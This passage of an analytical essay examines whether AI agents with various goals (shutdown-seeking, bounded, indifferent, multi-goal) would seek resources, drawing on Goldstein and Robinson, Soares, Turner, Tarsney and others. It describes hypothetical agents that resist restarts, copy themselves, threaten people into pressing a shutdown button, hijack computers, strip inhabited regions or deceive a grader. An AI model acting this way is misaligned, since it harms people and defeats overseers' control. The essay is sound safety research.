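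The agent has less reason to guard against being restarted if it wants to minimize the time it spends running. Suppose it expects one restart in the next century and would need a minute to switch itself off again. Preventing the restart saves it one minute, so it won't spend more than a minute on prevention. But if it can write a program in ten seconds that will guard against restarts after it has stopped, it should do so, and its goal doesn't limit how many computers the program uses.

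A participant in the discussion on Arbital suggests giving the AI the goal that its chance of running a particular power-off routine be above 99.999 per cent. This margin for error leaves the AI no reason to reduce the remaining doubt. The same participant notes that the AI might be able to copy itself and leave the copy running.

Ruling out copies makes the goal harder to achieve. Any computer with enough memory could hold a copy, so the agent would prefer a world with fewer computers, but it may need a lot of computing power to find and destroy them. A limit on the agent's own computing steps also leaves it plenty of time to set up other machines. With a limit of 10¹⁸ steps and a processor that performs 10¹² per second, it can run for more than 11 days.

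### An AI that works in order to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. A system with access to its off switch would press it without doing anything useful. They therefore propose what they call an unfriendly environment, which keeps the AI from shutting down until it has done useful work or developed a dangerous ability.

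For example, designers who are afraid that an AI will learn to hack could put its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and offer to open the safe once the AI has completed enough tasks. If the AI learns to break the lock, it will use this ability to shut itself down. They could likewise put the shutdown instructions on a website if the AI isn't supposed to use the internet, or put the button outside a locked room that the AI isn't supposed to leave.

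Goldstein and Robinson claim that giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down has three safety benefits. First, shutdown is easier to define and reward than a goal like human flourishing. They suggest defining it as the AI's use of computing power falling below a threshold, and training the AI with a button that brings a large reward when pressed. Second, the goal removes many of the usual reasons to gather resources. Third, it works as a tripwire, because an AI that escapes its designers' control will switch itself off.

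The second benefit includes a reply to Bostrom's argument about over-verification. An AI that has made a thousand paperclips can keep checking them, but one that has shut down can't check anything. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, since anything that is thinking has not shut down. This seems right for an agent that wants to be switched off once, but an agent that wants to stay off can still doubt, before it shuts down, that it will stay off.

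Goldstein and Robinson nevertheless think that an AI seeking permanent shutdown may be safer than one seeking temporary shutdown, because the latter might set up defences to protect itself while it is off. Arbital's example suggests the opposite. The answer depends on what people will do with the AI afterwards. An AI that wants to stay off has a reason to stop people who plan to restart it, but can leave everything to people who plan to delete it. Goldstein and Robinson expect designers to learn from each failure and start again with a new version. They also mention the particular danger of an AI that regards all similar versions as itself and tries to destroy the world so that none of them can run.

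The agent may also doubt that its attempt to shut down will work. Suppose that pressing the button works 99 per cent of the time, and that if it fails, people will never let the agent try again. The agent could overpower them first and then press the button as often as it likes. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might stop the agent from overpowering them, so it does better to press the button right away. In this example, the agent should try to overpower people only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. Goldstein and Robinson add that people who notice such an attempt can let the agent shut down. But if the agent expects this, it has nothing to lose by trying, because it will be shut down whether it succeeds or fails.

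The unfriendly environment also gives the agent a use for computers. Suppose the code for the safe is 60 binary digits long and the agent can try a billion codes per second. Finding the right one would take about 18 years on average. With a thousand such computers, it would take less than a week. If the assigned work takes a month and the agent is in a hurry, it should try to get the thousand computers.

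Goldstein and Robinson accept that their AI may seem to have more reason than others to develop dangerous abilities, but reply that most AIs would find such abilities useful and that theirs would use them only to shut down. That is a fair point about what the AI does once it has those abilities, but if it hijacked a thousand computers to develop them, it would already have harmed their owners. Their better answer is that designers should make the assigned work the easiest way to shut down, so that any other way would require a large leap in ability. The AI's demand for computation therefore depends on how hard it is to shut down any other way and on whether people let it shut down once it has done the work.

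A shutdown-seeking AI could also build other AIs to help with its work. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make them safe, and probably shutdown-seeking too, because a badly designed helper could behave in ways it doesn't want. But the AI has a reason to care about this only if the helper might interfere with the AI's own shutdown, because nothing the helper does afterwards affects the AI's goal.

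### Threatening people into pressing the button

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that pursues an ordinary goal but shuts down when someone presses a button. In their model, the agent acts, people either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent gets utility from its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does.

This second utility is hard to set. Suppose the ordinary goal is worth 10 and there is a 10 per cent chance that people will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. Threatening people takes effort that reduces the ordinary goal's value to 9, and raises the chance of a press to 90 per cent. Disabling the button reduces the value to 9.8 and the chance of a press to zero. The table shows the agent's expected utility for each action.

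| Utility of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Threaten people | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 11 | 18.9 | 9.8 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth between 8 and about 10.1. The range would be narrower if people were easier to threaten or the button easier to disable. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent will prevent a press if it values shutdown too little and cause one if it values shutdown too much. They consider too high a value potentially very dangerous, because the purpose of the button is to stop a misbehaving AI. An agent that can't press the button itself may therefore do harm so that people will press it.

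Thornley (2024) extends these results to agents that don't maximize expected utility in *The shutdown problem*, and proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice early on to influence whether someone presses the button later. A shutdown-seeking AI has no ordinary goal to sacrifice, so it will make threats whenever they are the most reliable way to get the button pressed.

Goldstein and Robinson consider two versions of the objection. The AI's manipulation might harm people, or it might succeed so often that the AI is never on long enough to be useful. They reply that in either case the designers have built the unfriendly environment badly and can improve it. Suppose an AI that should be drawing cute animals starts producing disturbing images so that people will turn it off. The designers turn it off and change the next version so that producing such images no longer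 helps it achieve its goal. They argue that for the objection to be decisive, a critic would have to show that *no* environment could work. They think this would be difficult, but leave the possibility open for superintelligent systems.

This answer is reasonable when the first failure is a disturbing picture, but much less reassuring when it is a threat to a city's water supply. How far the AI has to go to get shut down depends on the people in charge. If they switch it off at the first sign of trouble, it needs only a little mischief, which takes hardly any computation. If they refuse to give in, it has to find something they can't ignore, which may take more resources.

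One of their proposals is to punish misbehavior with a slow shutdown, which reduces the AI's computing power until it is almost off but can't speed up the process. This will deter an AI only if it prefers to be off sooner rather than later, so the designers would have to give it this impatience along with its main goal. For example, suppose an AI has a discount half-life of one day and can earn a shutdown by finishing its work in two days. It values that shutdown at 1/4 of an immediate one and a slow shutdown lasting five days at 1/32, so it will do the work.

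They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test whether the process is safe, and then using the same process to build AIs with other goals. Users would then not have AIs that keep asking to be switched off, but the AIs in general use would lack the tripwire.

Soares and colleagues examine a different solution, called utility indifference, which adjusts the utility of shutting down so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. Until someone presses it, the agent acts exactly as if no one ever will, so it wants computers as much as an ordinary agent does. It also won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to ensure that machines it builds obey a shutdown command.

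An agent that is indifferent to shutdown still has preferences about other things, and these can even give it a reason to press the shutdown button itself. Suppose its ordinary goal gives it a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility rises from 5 to 10.

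### Rewards that make death attractive

Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI trained to press a shutdown button might come to care about pressing the button, and so disconnect its wires to be able to press it again. They suggest building the desire for shutdown into the reward system itself, and cite a result from *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016).

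The result is about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can therefore add up to less than 1.

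Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no action. A dead agent collects no rewards, so death adds zero to its total, although nobody chose that number. They prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all its rewards are positive or zero, assuming it has an alternative worth more than zero. If all its rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

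*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) includes an example that makes the effect easy to calculate. At each step, a safe action brings a reward of 1, while a risky action has a 50% chance of bringing a reward of 2 and otherwise ends everything before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. The table gives the value of always choosing the safe or risky action, and of choosing a fatal action that ends everything immediately.

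| Rewards for the safe and risky actions | Meaning of the missing probability | Safe | Risky | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| −2 and −1 | Death | −2 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| −2 and −1 | Ignorance | −2 | −1.67 | −2 |

If the missing probability means death, subtracting 3 from both rewards reverses the agent's ranking of the three actions, because death's reward stays at zero while the others fall. An agent that couldn't die would keep the same ranking, since every possible future would lose the same amount. A designer can prevent the reversal by describing death explicitly and subtracting 3 from its reward at every step too.

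An agent with positive rewards can use computers to stay alive and earn more. An agent with negative rewards can do no better than die at once, so its goal is satiable, and computers help only if it can't yet do so. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could work as a tripwire, since an agent that became able to destroy itself would do so instead of making itself more intelligent. They concede that a suicidal agent is dangerous in itself and that giving it a safe way to die is a significant design problem.

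AIXI also learns about danger in an odd way. Suppose it starts out thinking that an off switch is equally likely to work one time in ten or never. After 20 presses without effect, the odds are about eight to one that the switch never works. AIXI can't receive the evidence that would count most strongly the other way, because it would be dead. Martin and colleagues prove that surviving a risk always makes AIXI more confident, relative to the truth, in a version of its environment where death is impossible. An agent that wanted to die might therefore give up on a switch that occasionally works and look for something more elaborate. (If it has never jumped off a cliff, it can go on believing that jumping would kill it.)

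The result depends on treating the missing probability as death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, and consider an agent that assumes the worst possible rewards from then on. In their example, this agent prefers the risky action whichever set of rewards it gets, as the last two rows of the table show, so subtracting 3 no longer makes death attractive. They do not claim that ignorance justifies such pessimism. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that real agents may behave differently, since AIXI is impossible to compute. Their result is best taken as a warning that the choice between positive and negative rewards can give an agent an attitude to shutdown that nobody intended.

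### Wanting to know less

Most computation neither helps nor harms an agent that wants to stay ignorant of one fact. If the agent doesn't want to know who won an election, calculating digits of pi has no effect on its goal, but reading the news is harmful, as is any calculation that might reveal the winner.

An agent that aims to stay ignorant of an election result may have to work at it. It could build a filter that removes every mention of the result from the news before the agent reads it. The filter would then hold the information the agent is avoiding, which is acceptable only if the filter doesn't count as part of the agent. The agent might also infer the result from what is missing, so intelligence is a disadvantage to it, at least for reasoning about elections. If the filter removes forty reports of street parties in one candidate's home town, a more intelligent agent is more likely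 to conclude that the candidate won.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In qualifying it, he grants that an intelligent mind could have "an urgent desire to be stupid", but if it can modify itself, it "might not remain intelligent for very long".

The desire to be stupid may be quite stable. Bostrom argues in the same paper that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them. Until it succeeds, an agent that wants to be stupid has this reason too. Afterwards it may no longer be able to represent the goal, since Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might be incapable of complex motivations. It would then not object if someone made it intelligent again.

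The word "urgent" matters because an agent in no hurry might stay intelligent for years while it makes sure that nobody can ever restore its abilities, and it could use a great many computers for this. An agent might also stay intelligent because it has no way to modify itself. If it wants only to be less intelligent than its designers, it could try to make them more intelligent, which would give it a lasting use for computation.

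A capable agent can stay ignorant of a single fact more easily than it can stay ignorant in general, because it can still excel at everything that has no bearing on that fact. If it learns the fact by accident, it may be able to delete the memory, but it would also have to delete anything that would let it work the fact out again.

### Indifference between all outcomes

An agent that considers all outcomes equally good never has a reason to continue or to stop, just like an agent whose deadline has passed. Arbital points out that giving an AI this utility function is not a way to shut it down. The AI's behavior would depend on the rest of its machinery, which might keep running in some coherent and harmful way.

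Arbital therefore requires more than an absence of motives, since a rock has none either. A proper shutdown goal would make a generally intelligent agent switch itself off and do nothing else, even if it could bring about any other outcome.

Complete indifference is also fragile. As Soares and colleagues note, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number leaves its preferences unchanged. An agent that cares only about paperclips will therefore pursue them just as hard whether it values each one at a trillionth of a unit or a million units. If a designer gradually weakens an agent's only desire, the agent's behavior will not change until the desire reaches exactly zero.

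Thornley describes a way to lack a preference that is more robust than indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it is improved even slightly, but an agent with what he calls a preferential gap between them may still have no preference. For example, a person who can't choose between two very different careers usually still can't choose after one of them offers an extra dollar a year.

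## How common these goals are among possible goals

The convergence claim is about almost any goal, so listing exceptions can't refute it unless we know what share of possible goals they make up. Counting can't determine that share, because there are infinitely many exceptions and infinitely many other goals. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second.

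"Most goals" has no definite meaning without a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of goals a share of the total. There are infinitely many possible goals, and proportions in an infinite collection depend on how its members are ordered. For example, every second whole number is even in the usual order. If the numbers are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, each still appears exactly once, but only every third one is even.

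### Regions that an agent doesn't care about

We can avoid choosing a measure by asking what agents do with things their goals are not about. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a finite number of regions. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and carries out the plan with the highest total. Some actions need resources, which can include technology as well as matter and energy, and some actions produce more. The agent can use resources from one region in any other.

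An agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility for it. A plan for the region is a "cheap lunch" if it returns whatever resources it borrows and produces new ones, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent with enough spare resources never loses utility by adding a cheap lunch in a region to which it is indifferent, and that it gains utility if its best plan elsewhere needs the new resources. In that case, the agent will strip the region even if it is inhabited, and will trade with the inhabitants only if trading brings in more than taking. They are arguing against the hope that a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone.

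Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof assumes that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action". In their model, collecting resources doesn't delay anything the agent cares about, so the model leaves out goals for which time matters. The proof also assumes that the result of every action is certain. An agent that can make its 32 paperclips with what it already has will therefore never keep rechecking that it has made them, and taking another region's resources is just as good for it as leaving the region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't specify which of several equally good plans an agent picks.

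A goal chosen at random is also very unlikely to be exactly indifferent to a region. If the utility of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the chance that all the states of a region get the same number is zero. But people often describe goals that ignore most of the universe, such as making paperclips. The model therefore matters most if such easily described goals make up a large share of all possible goals.

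### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an ideal agent would do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. For a position s and a discount factor γ,

power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · average over R of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R is a reward function and V is the most discounted reward that the agent can collect from s under R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being at s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

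Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent is patient enough that the time it takes to reach a state doesn't matter. If it can reach n states and stay in the one with the highest reward, its power is n/(n + 1). An agent that is permanently switched off has only one state, so its power is 1/2. Two states give it 2/3, a hundred give it 0.990 and a thousand give it 0.999. An agent that can already reach a hundred states would therefore, on average, give up very little to reach nine hundred more.

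To avoid relying on one set of probabilities, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of assigning the same rewards to different states. They say that most reward functions favour an action if more of these rearrangements favour it than disfavour it. They acknowledge that this counts every rearrangement equally, although some may be likelier in practice. Turner and Tadepalli compared the six orders in the Pac-Man example in the same way.

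The position that gives an agent more power isn't always the better choice for most agents. In one counterexample, an agent chooses between a position with a power of 3/4 and one with a power of 2/3, and the second is better for two thirds of reward functions. The first position gives access to everything the second does and one thing more, but going there is a detour for an agent that doesn't want the extra thing. A data center could likewise be a detour for an agent that doesn't need the extra computation.

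Their main definition also gives little value to computation as an aid to thinking, because an ideal agent already knows its best policy. In an appendix, they replace that policy with the best one the agent *knows about*. Their example has five possible final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among 10^(10^10). With the same evenly spread rewards as before, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy states has a power of 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has a power of 5/6. Computation that helps an agent find such actions increases its power under this second definition, even if nothing else in the world changes.

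### Wider options

Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes, of which there are at least three. He doesn't assume that they maximize a sum of rewards over time. They choose between lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. A position gives an agent more power if it makes a wider range of lotteries available.

His random agent is no more likely to favor one outcome than another. Its utility function could fall in any range, but there is no chance that it values all outcomes equally. If one path offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to take the first path. If the first path widens the range of lotteries in *every* direction, the agent is practically certain to take it.

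For example, suppose there are three outcomes and an agent can aim at any one of them. It succeeds half the time without a computer and 60 per cent of the time with one, and when it fails it gets one of the other two outcomes at random. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected value of 0.625 without the computer and 0.7 with it, so it would accept a risk of up to about 10.7 per cent of getting the worst outcome to have the computer. Any other agent that prefers some outcomes to others would also accept some risk, because the computer makes it more likely to get whichever outcome it prefers.

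Tarsney gives computation as an example of a resource that could widen an agent's options like this, but says that treating it this way "involves quite a bit of idealization". Buying a real computer takes money that the agent could have spent on something else, and it rules out some outcomes, including the one in which nobody bought a computer. He thinks real choices rarely, if ever, offer strictly wider options. But he compares the result to Good's theorem, which is informative even though information is almost never free.

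Excluding agents that value all outcomes equally removes one of the exceptions by assumption. This probably makes little difference, because any preference at all, however faint, brings an agent back under the theorem. The larger limitation is that many pairs of options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities:

| | Rule out one outcome and get one of the other three at random | Raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others |
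|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes one outcome and finds the rest perfect | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes one outcome and finds the rest worthless | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent is satisfied by most outcomes and wants protection against the one bad one, while the second is satisfied by few and wants to be able to bring about a specific outcome. Which ability a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each kind of agent is, and the assumptions leave that open. Tarsney proves that no definition of power that ranks every pair of options can avoid this problem. The choice between a faster processor and a better lock may well be of this kind.

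He expects the theory to predict more about agents that could gain almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent with preferences would do better in that position, unless its prospects are already excellent or getting there is too costly. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can hope for anything of the kind, the theory may predict very little. (He adds that even an evens chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.)

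### Gallow's weaker biases

Gallow also chooses desires at random, but lets an agent care about everything that happens, including what it does along the way. He assumes that no possible world is more likely than another to satisfy the agent, that its satisfaction with any world is as likely to be a given amount above average as the same amount below, and that its attitude to each world is independent of its attitude to the others. Under these assumptions, an agent making a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. If it is choosing whether to buy a computer, we should expect it to do so half the time.

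With three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance. If the random desires also follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose acts with more predictable results. In Gallow's illustration, the chances for three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also finds biases towards keeping present desires and towards acts that lead to more choices later.

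He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. If anything, he thinks enhancement leaves more to chance, because an agent doesn't know what it will choose once it is more intelligent. On this view, a random agent has slightly less than even odds of wanting more computation for thinking.

One reply is that this leaves out the main reason to become more intelligent, which is to make better choices later. Suppose one box holds a red ball and another holds a blue ball, and an agent that wants the red ball needs a computer to work out which box it is in. The agent gets the red ball half the time without the computer and every time with it, so the computer makes the result more predictable, even though the agent can't say in advance which box it will open. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point about playing chess against a program with enormous computing power. You can't predict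 its next move, but you can be fairly sure that it will win.

This reply seems right about enhancement that helps an agent get something it can already name, but it is weaker when the agent doesn't know what it will find worth doing after more thought. Gallow also takes later choices into account, since his third bias is about them. If an agent can take one of five prizes as it is offered or wait for the next, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, it passes up the first prize four times in five. This bias would favour getting a computer that opens up more choices.

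However, Gallow shows that the bias can lead agents away from what people usually mean by power. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires would often prefer roulette, because it can lead to more possible futures. Similarly, an agent might face more choices after selling its computer and travelling the world than after buying a second computer.

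### What would help and what an agent will do

Like Gallow, Thorstad distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it would pursue. He also asks whether a wide range of agents would pursue useful things far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The convergence claim is only about what would be useful, so proving it would not settle whether agents will seek more computation or how far they would go to get it.

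Thorstad's objection to the theorem about power and shutdown shows how much the result depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. Suppose an agent can end up switched off or in one of nine active states, and the rewards are independent and random. It prefers to be switched off one time in ten. Now suppose the off state is replaced with what he calls Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland 10 times out of 11.

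This result implies that designers can make agents harmless by offering them enough sheep to count. We could instead reject it because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting 40 sheep and counting 41. That response is surely better, but it means we no longer treat every arrangement of rewards as equally likely. It therefore also undermines the original count, in which shutdown did badly only because it was a single state.

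Thorstad also asks why it should matter what an agent would do if someone rearranged its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but many rearrangements of his values would lead him to do something terrible. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options multiplies those rearrangements without making him more likely to commit a crime. The values that matter are those the agent could easily have ended up with, which depend on how it acquired its values. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They offer their count as a default for when nobody has other information, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they may fail.

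### End states, histories and short descriptions

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from differences in what the goals are about. Suppose an agent first decides whether to get a computer and then presses one of two keys. Without the computer, both keys lead to outcome X, but with it, one leads to X and the other to Y.

| What the random goals are about | Agents that do better with the computer | Agents that do better without it | Agents for which it makes no difference |
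|---|---|---|---|
| The final outcome, X or Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The whole history, including the computer and the key | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If only the outcome matters, the computer helps every agent that prefers Y and harms none. If the whole history matters, there are four histories, two with the computer and two without, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Convergence has disappeared, although the computer can do exactly what it could before. (If an agent without the computer had only one key to press, two thirds of agents would want the computer, because two of the three histories would include it.)

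Gallow defends goals about whole histories by arguing that real agents can care about what they do as well as how things turn out. An agent that loves calculating pi might not want to interrupt its work to collect more computers. But the measure also includes an enormous number of strange goals. A random goal about sequences of 100 key presses assigns a separate value to each of about 10³⁰ sequences. Nobody could write such a goal down, and any behavior is ideal under some goal of this kind.

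Most people's goals lie in between. They care mainly about results, but also about how they get them. Tarsney suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to dislike seeking power for its own sake as to like it. Suppose that a computer improves the outcome by g, and that the agent's attitude to having a computer adds a uniformly random amount between −1 and 1. The agent then wants the computer with a probability of (1 + g)/2, which is 75 per cent for g = 0.5 but only 50.5 per cent for g = 0.01. More agents want the computer than don't, as Tarsney expects, but when the practical benefit is small, the majority is too slight to help much in predicting what an agent wants.

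Another measure gives more weight to goals that are simple to describe. If the shortest description of a goal is L binary digits long, the goal gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Each extra digit halves the weight, so adding a clause that takes 20 digits divides it by about a million. The strange goals about key presses then get almost no weight, because most of them have no description much shorter than the full list of values.

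This is the basis for a view on the Alignment Forum's wiki that exceptions to convergence need deliberate engineering. The view fits several goals from earlier sections. For example, "make 32 paperclips" is short to state, but an agent with that goal may check its work forever. Preventing this takes something like an impact penalty, and Armstrong and Levinstein's version needs a list of millions of facts about the world.

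But some exceptions are very short. "Switch off" doesn't require a definition of a paperclip, and the shortest utility function of all may be the one that gives every outcome a value of zero. Length also depends on the language, and low-impact goals would be short too in a language that had a single word for "without side effects". Translating between languages changes the length of every description by at most a fixed number of digits, but for short goals that can be enough to change which one is shorter. So the wiki's view is plausible for exceptions that also do useful work, but much less plausible for exceptions in general. In any case, we can infer little from it about the goals that machines will really have unless designers or training processes favour goals with short descriptions.

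### Agents with several goals

All these measures treat an agent's preferences as a single goal, but an agent may want many things at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one open-ended goal among many is enough to make an agent want ever more resources. If they are right, exceptions are rarer among agents than among goals, because an agent is an exception only if all of its goals are.

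Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.999999 to making 32 paperclips and 0.000001 to calculating digits of pi. With R data centers working on pi, its utility is

0.999999 · (1 if it has made the paperclips, otherwise 0) + 0.000001 · R/(R + 1)

While the agent is still making paperclips, the second goal hardly matters. All the data centers in the world would add less than a millionth to its utility, so it won't seek them if doing so lowers its chance of making the paperclips by more than about one in a million.

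Once it has made the paperclips, and assuming it has no doubt about this, the first term is the same whatever it does next. Only pi is left to decide between its options. The first data center adds half a millionth to its utility, which is tiny, but nothing else the agent could do adds more. Since multiplying all its utilities by a million wouldn't change its choices, it will now pursue data centers exactly as an agent that cared only about pi would. (If it also wants the paperclips to last, it will still avoid risks to them of more than about one in a million.)

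The same arithmetic works against the argument if the agent also dislikes using resources. Suppose each data center subtracts a small amount c from the agent's utility. The best number of data centers is then √(0.000001/c) − 1, or zero if that is negative.

| Utility lost per data center | Best number of data centers |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 99 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 |

A weak open-ended goal can determine an agent's behavior because no other goal affects the choice, and a weak aversion can cancel it for the same reason. An aversion worth a millionth of the main goal is enough to stop the agent from acquiring even one computer.

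This depends on the agent placing a limited total value on digits of pi. If every digit added a millionth, without limit, a million digits would be worth more than the paperclips, and the agent might abandon the paperclips. Thorstad uses the phrase "rapid swamping" for agents that could achieve enough of some goal to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. We can learn very little from the weight on such a goal alone, because the agent can make up for a small weight with a large quantity. An unlimited benefit can outweigh an aversion too, just as it can outweigh an impact penalty.

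An agent with more goals is more likely to have an open-ended one, but also more likely to have an aversion to using resources. Suppose an agent has 20 independent goals, each with a 10 per cent chance of being open-ended, a 10 per cent chance of being such an aversion, and an 80 per cent chance of being neither. The agent has an 88 per cent chance of having at least one open-ended goal and the same chance of having at least one aversion. It has a 77 per cent chance of having both, in which case its behaviour depends on how strong they are. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore also needs the premise that aversions to using resources are rarer or weaker than open-ended goals.

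Not every scruple is an aversion of this kind. Thorstad writes that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI with the same scruples wouldn't break into a data center, but it might still buy every processor it could honestly afford, because its scruples would limit how it gets computers without giving it a reason to want fewer.

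## Which goals training is likely to produce

Training shapes a model's goals, so they are not a random draw from all possible goals. Developers take a neural network that has learned to predict text and adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. Much of this process favors short, bounded work. But the resulting models may still have final goals that more computation would help them achieve, because a model can keep to a limit in training without valuing the limit.

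### Limits on time, length and reward

Each attempt at a training task is an episode, which ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The reward often has a ceiling too. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write code. The reward was between 0 and 1, depending on how many tests the code passed, minus a small penalty for long code. Capping both rewards and episode length makes the greatest possible total reward finite, as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes. An agent that valued exactly this total would have a goal with both a maximum and a deadline.

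Discounting makes long attempts less rewarding. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the standard formula for the total reward of an episode with L steps:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(L−1) · r_(L−1)

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. If the only reward is 1 for a correct result at the last of L steps, the total is γ^(L−1). *ProCredit* (2026) calls this effect a "length tax" and studies it in language-model agents with γ = 0.95, where each step is one turn. A success after five turns is worth 0.81, and one after 40 turns is worth 0.14. ProCredit applies the discount only when it divides credit among an agent's turns, and scores whole attempts without it. Even so, discounting shortened the attempts on tasks at all three levels of difficulty.

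Multiplying the final reward by 0.95 for each turn taken discourages a model from over-verifying its work before submitting it. A model with an 80 per cent chance of success should take an extra turn to check only if that would raise its chance above 84.2 per cent. If its chance is already above 95 per cent, no check can make up for the delay. An agent that had made 32 paperclips with 99 per cent reliability would therefore learn to submit them without checking.

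Farquhar and colleagues used a simpler penalty in a gridworld, where an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing its task and loses 0.01 at every step.

| Steps taken to succeed | Reward discounted by 0.95 per step | Reward of 1, minus 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | −1.00 |

If an agent could give up at any time for a reward of zero, it would learn from the fixed penalty to do so whenever success was more than 100 steps away. With discounting, it would never learn to give up, because even a very late success is worth more than zero.

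Other limits restrict a system's computation without giving the model any goal about computation. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning* adds a small component that learns when to cut a model's reasoning short. The reasoning model stays frozen, so it keeps whatever goals it had.

Short episodes don't necessarily teach an agent that time is short. The same time limit can teach agents different goals depending on how the learning algorithm treats interruptions. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes experiments that return an agent to the start of a small environment at random moments. The learning algorithm ignores the jump back, so in the simplest environments the best policy is the same as it would be without interruptions. If the algorithm instead treated each interruption as the end of all reward, the agent would learn to hurry.

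### Goals that fit the same training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's behavior in the situations it encountered during training is optimal. The paper's example is the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is the coin and an agent whose goal is the end of the level behave identically as long as the coin stays there. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

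A budget can work like the position of the coin. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions in at most 2,000 tokens, and the grader gives 1 for each correct answer within the limit. Several goals fit this training equally well, but they would lead to different behavior if the developers lifted the limit and offered the model a data center.

| What the model values | What it does without the limit |
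|---|---|
| A correct answer within 2,000 tokens | Stops by 2,000 tokens, but may use other machines whose tokens don't count |
| A correct answer, however long it takes | Goes on checking for as long as checking uses up nothing it values |
| A high score from the grader | Uses the computers for whatever raises the score, which could include deceiving the grader |

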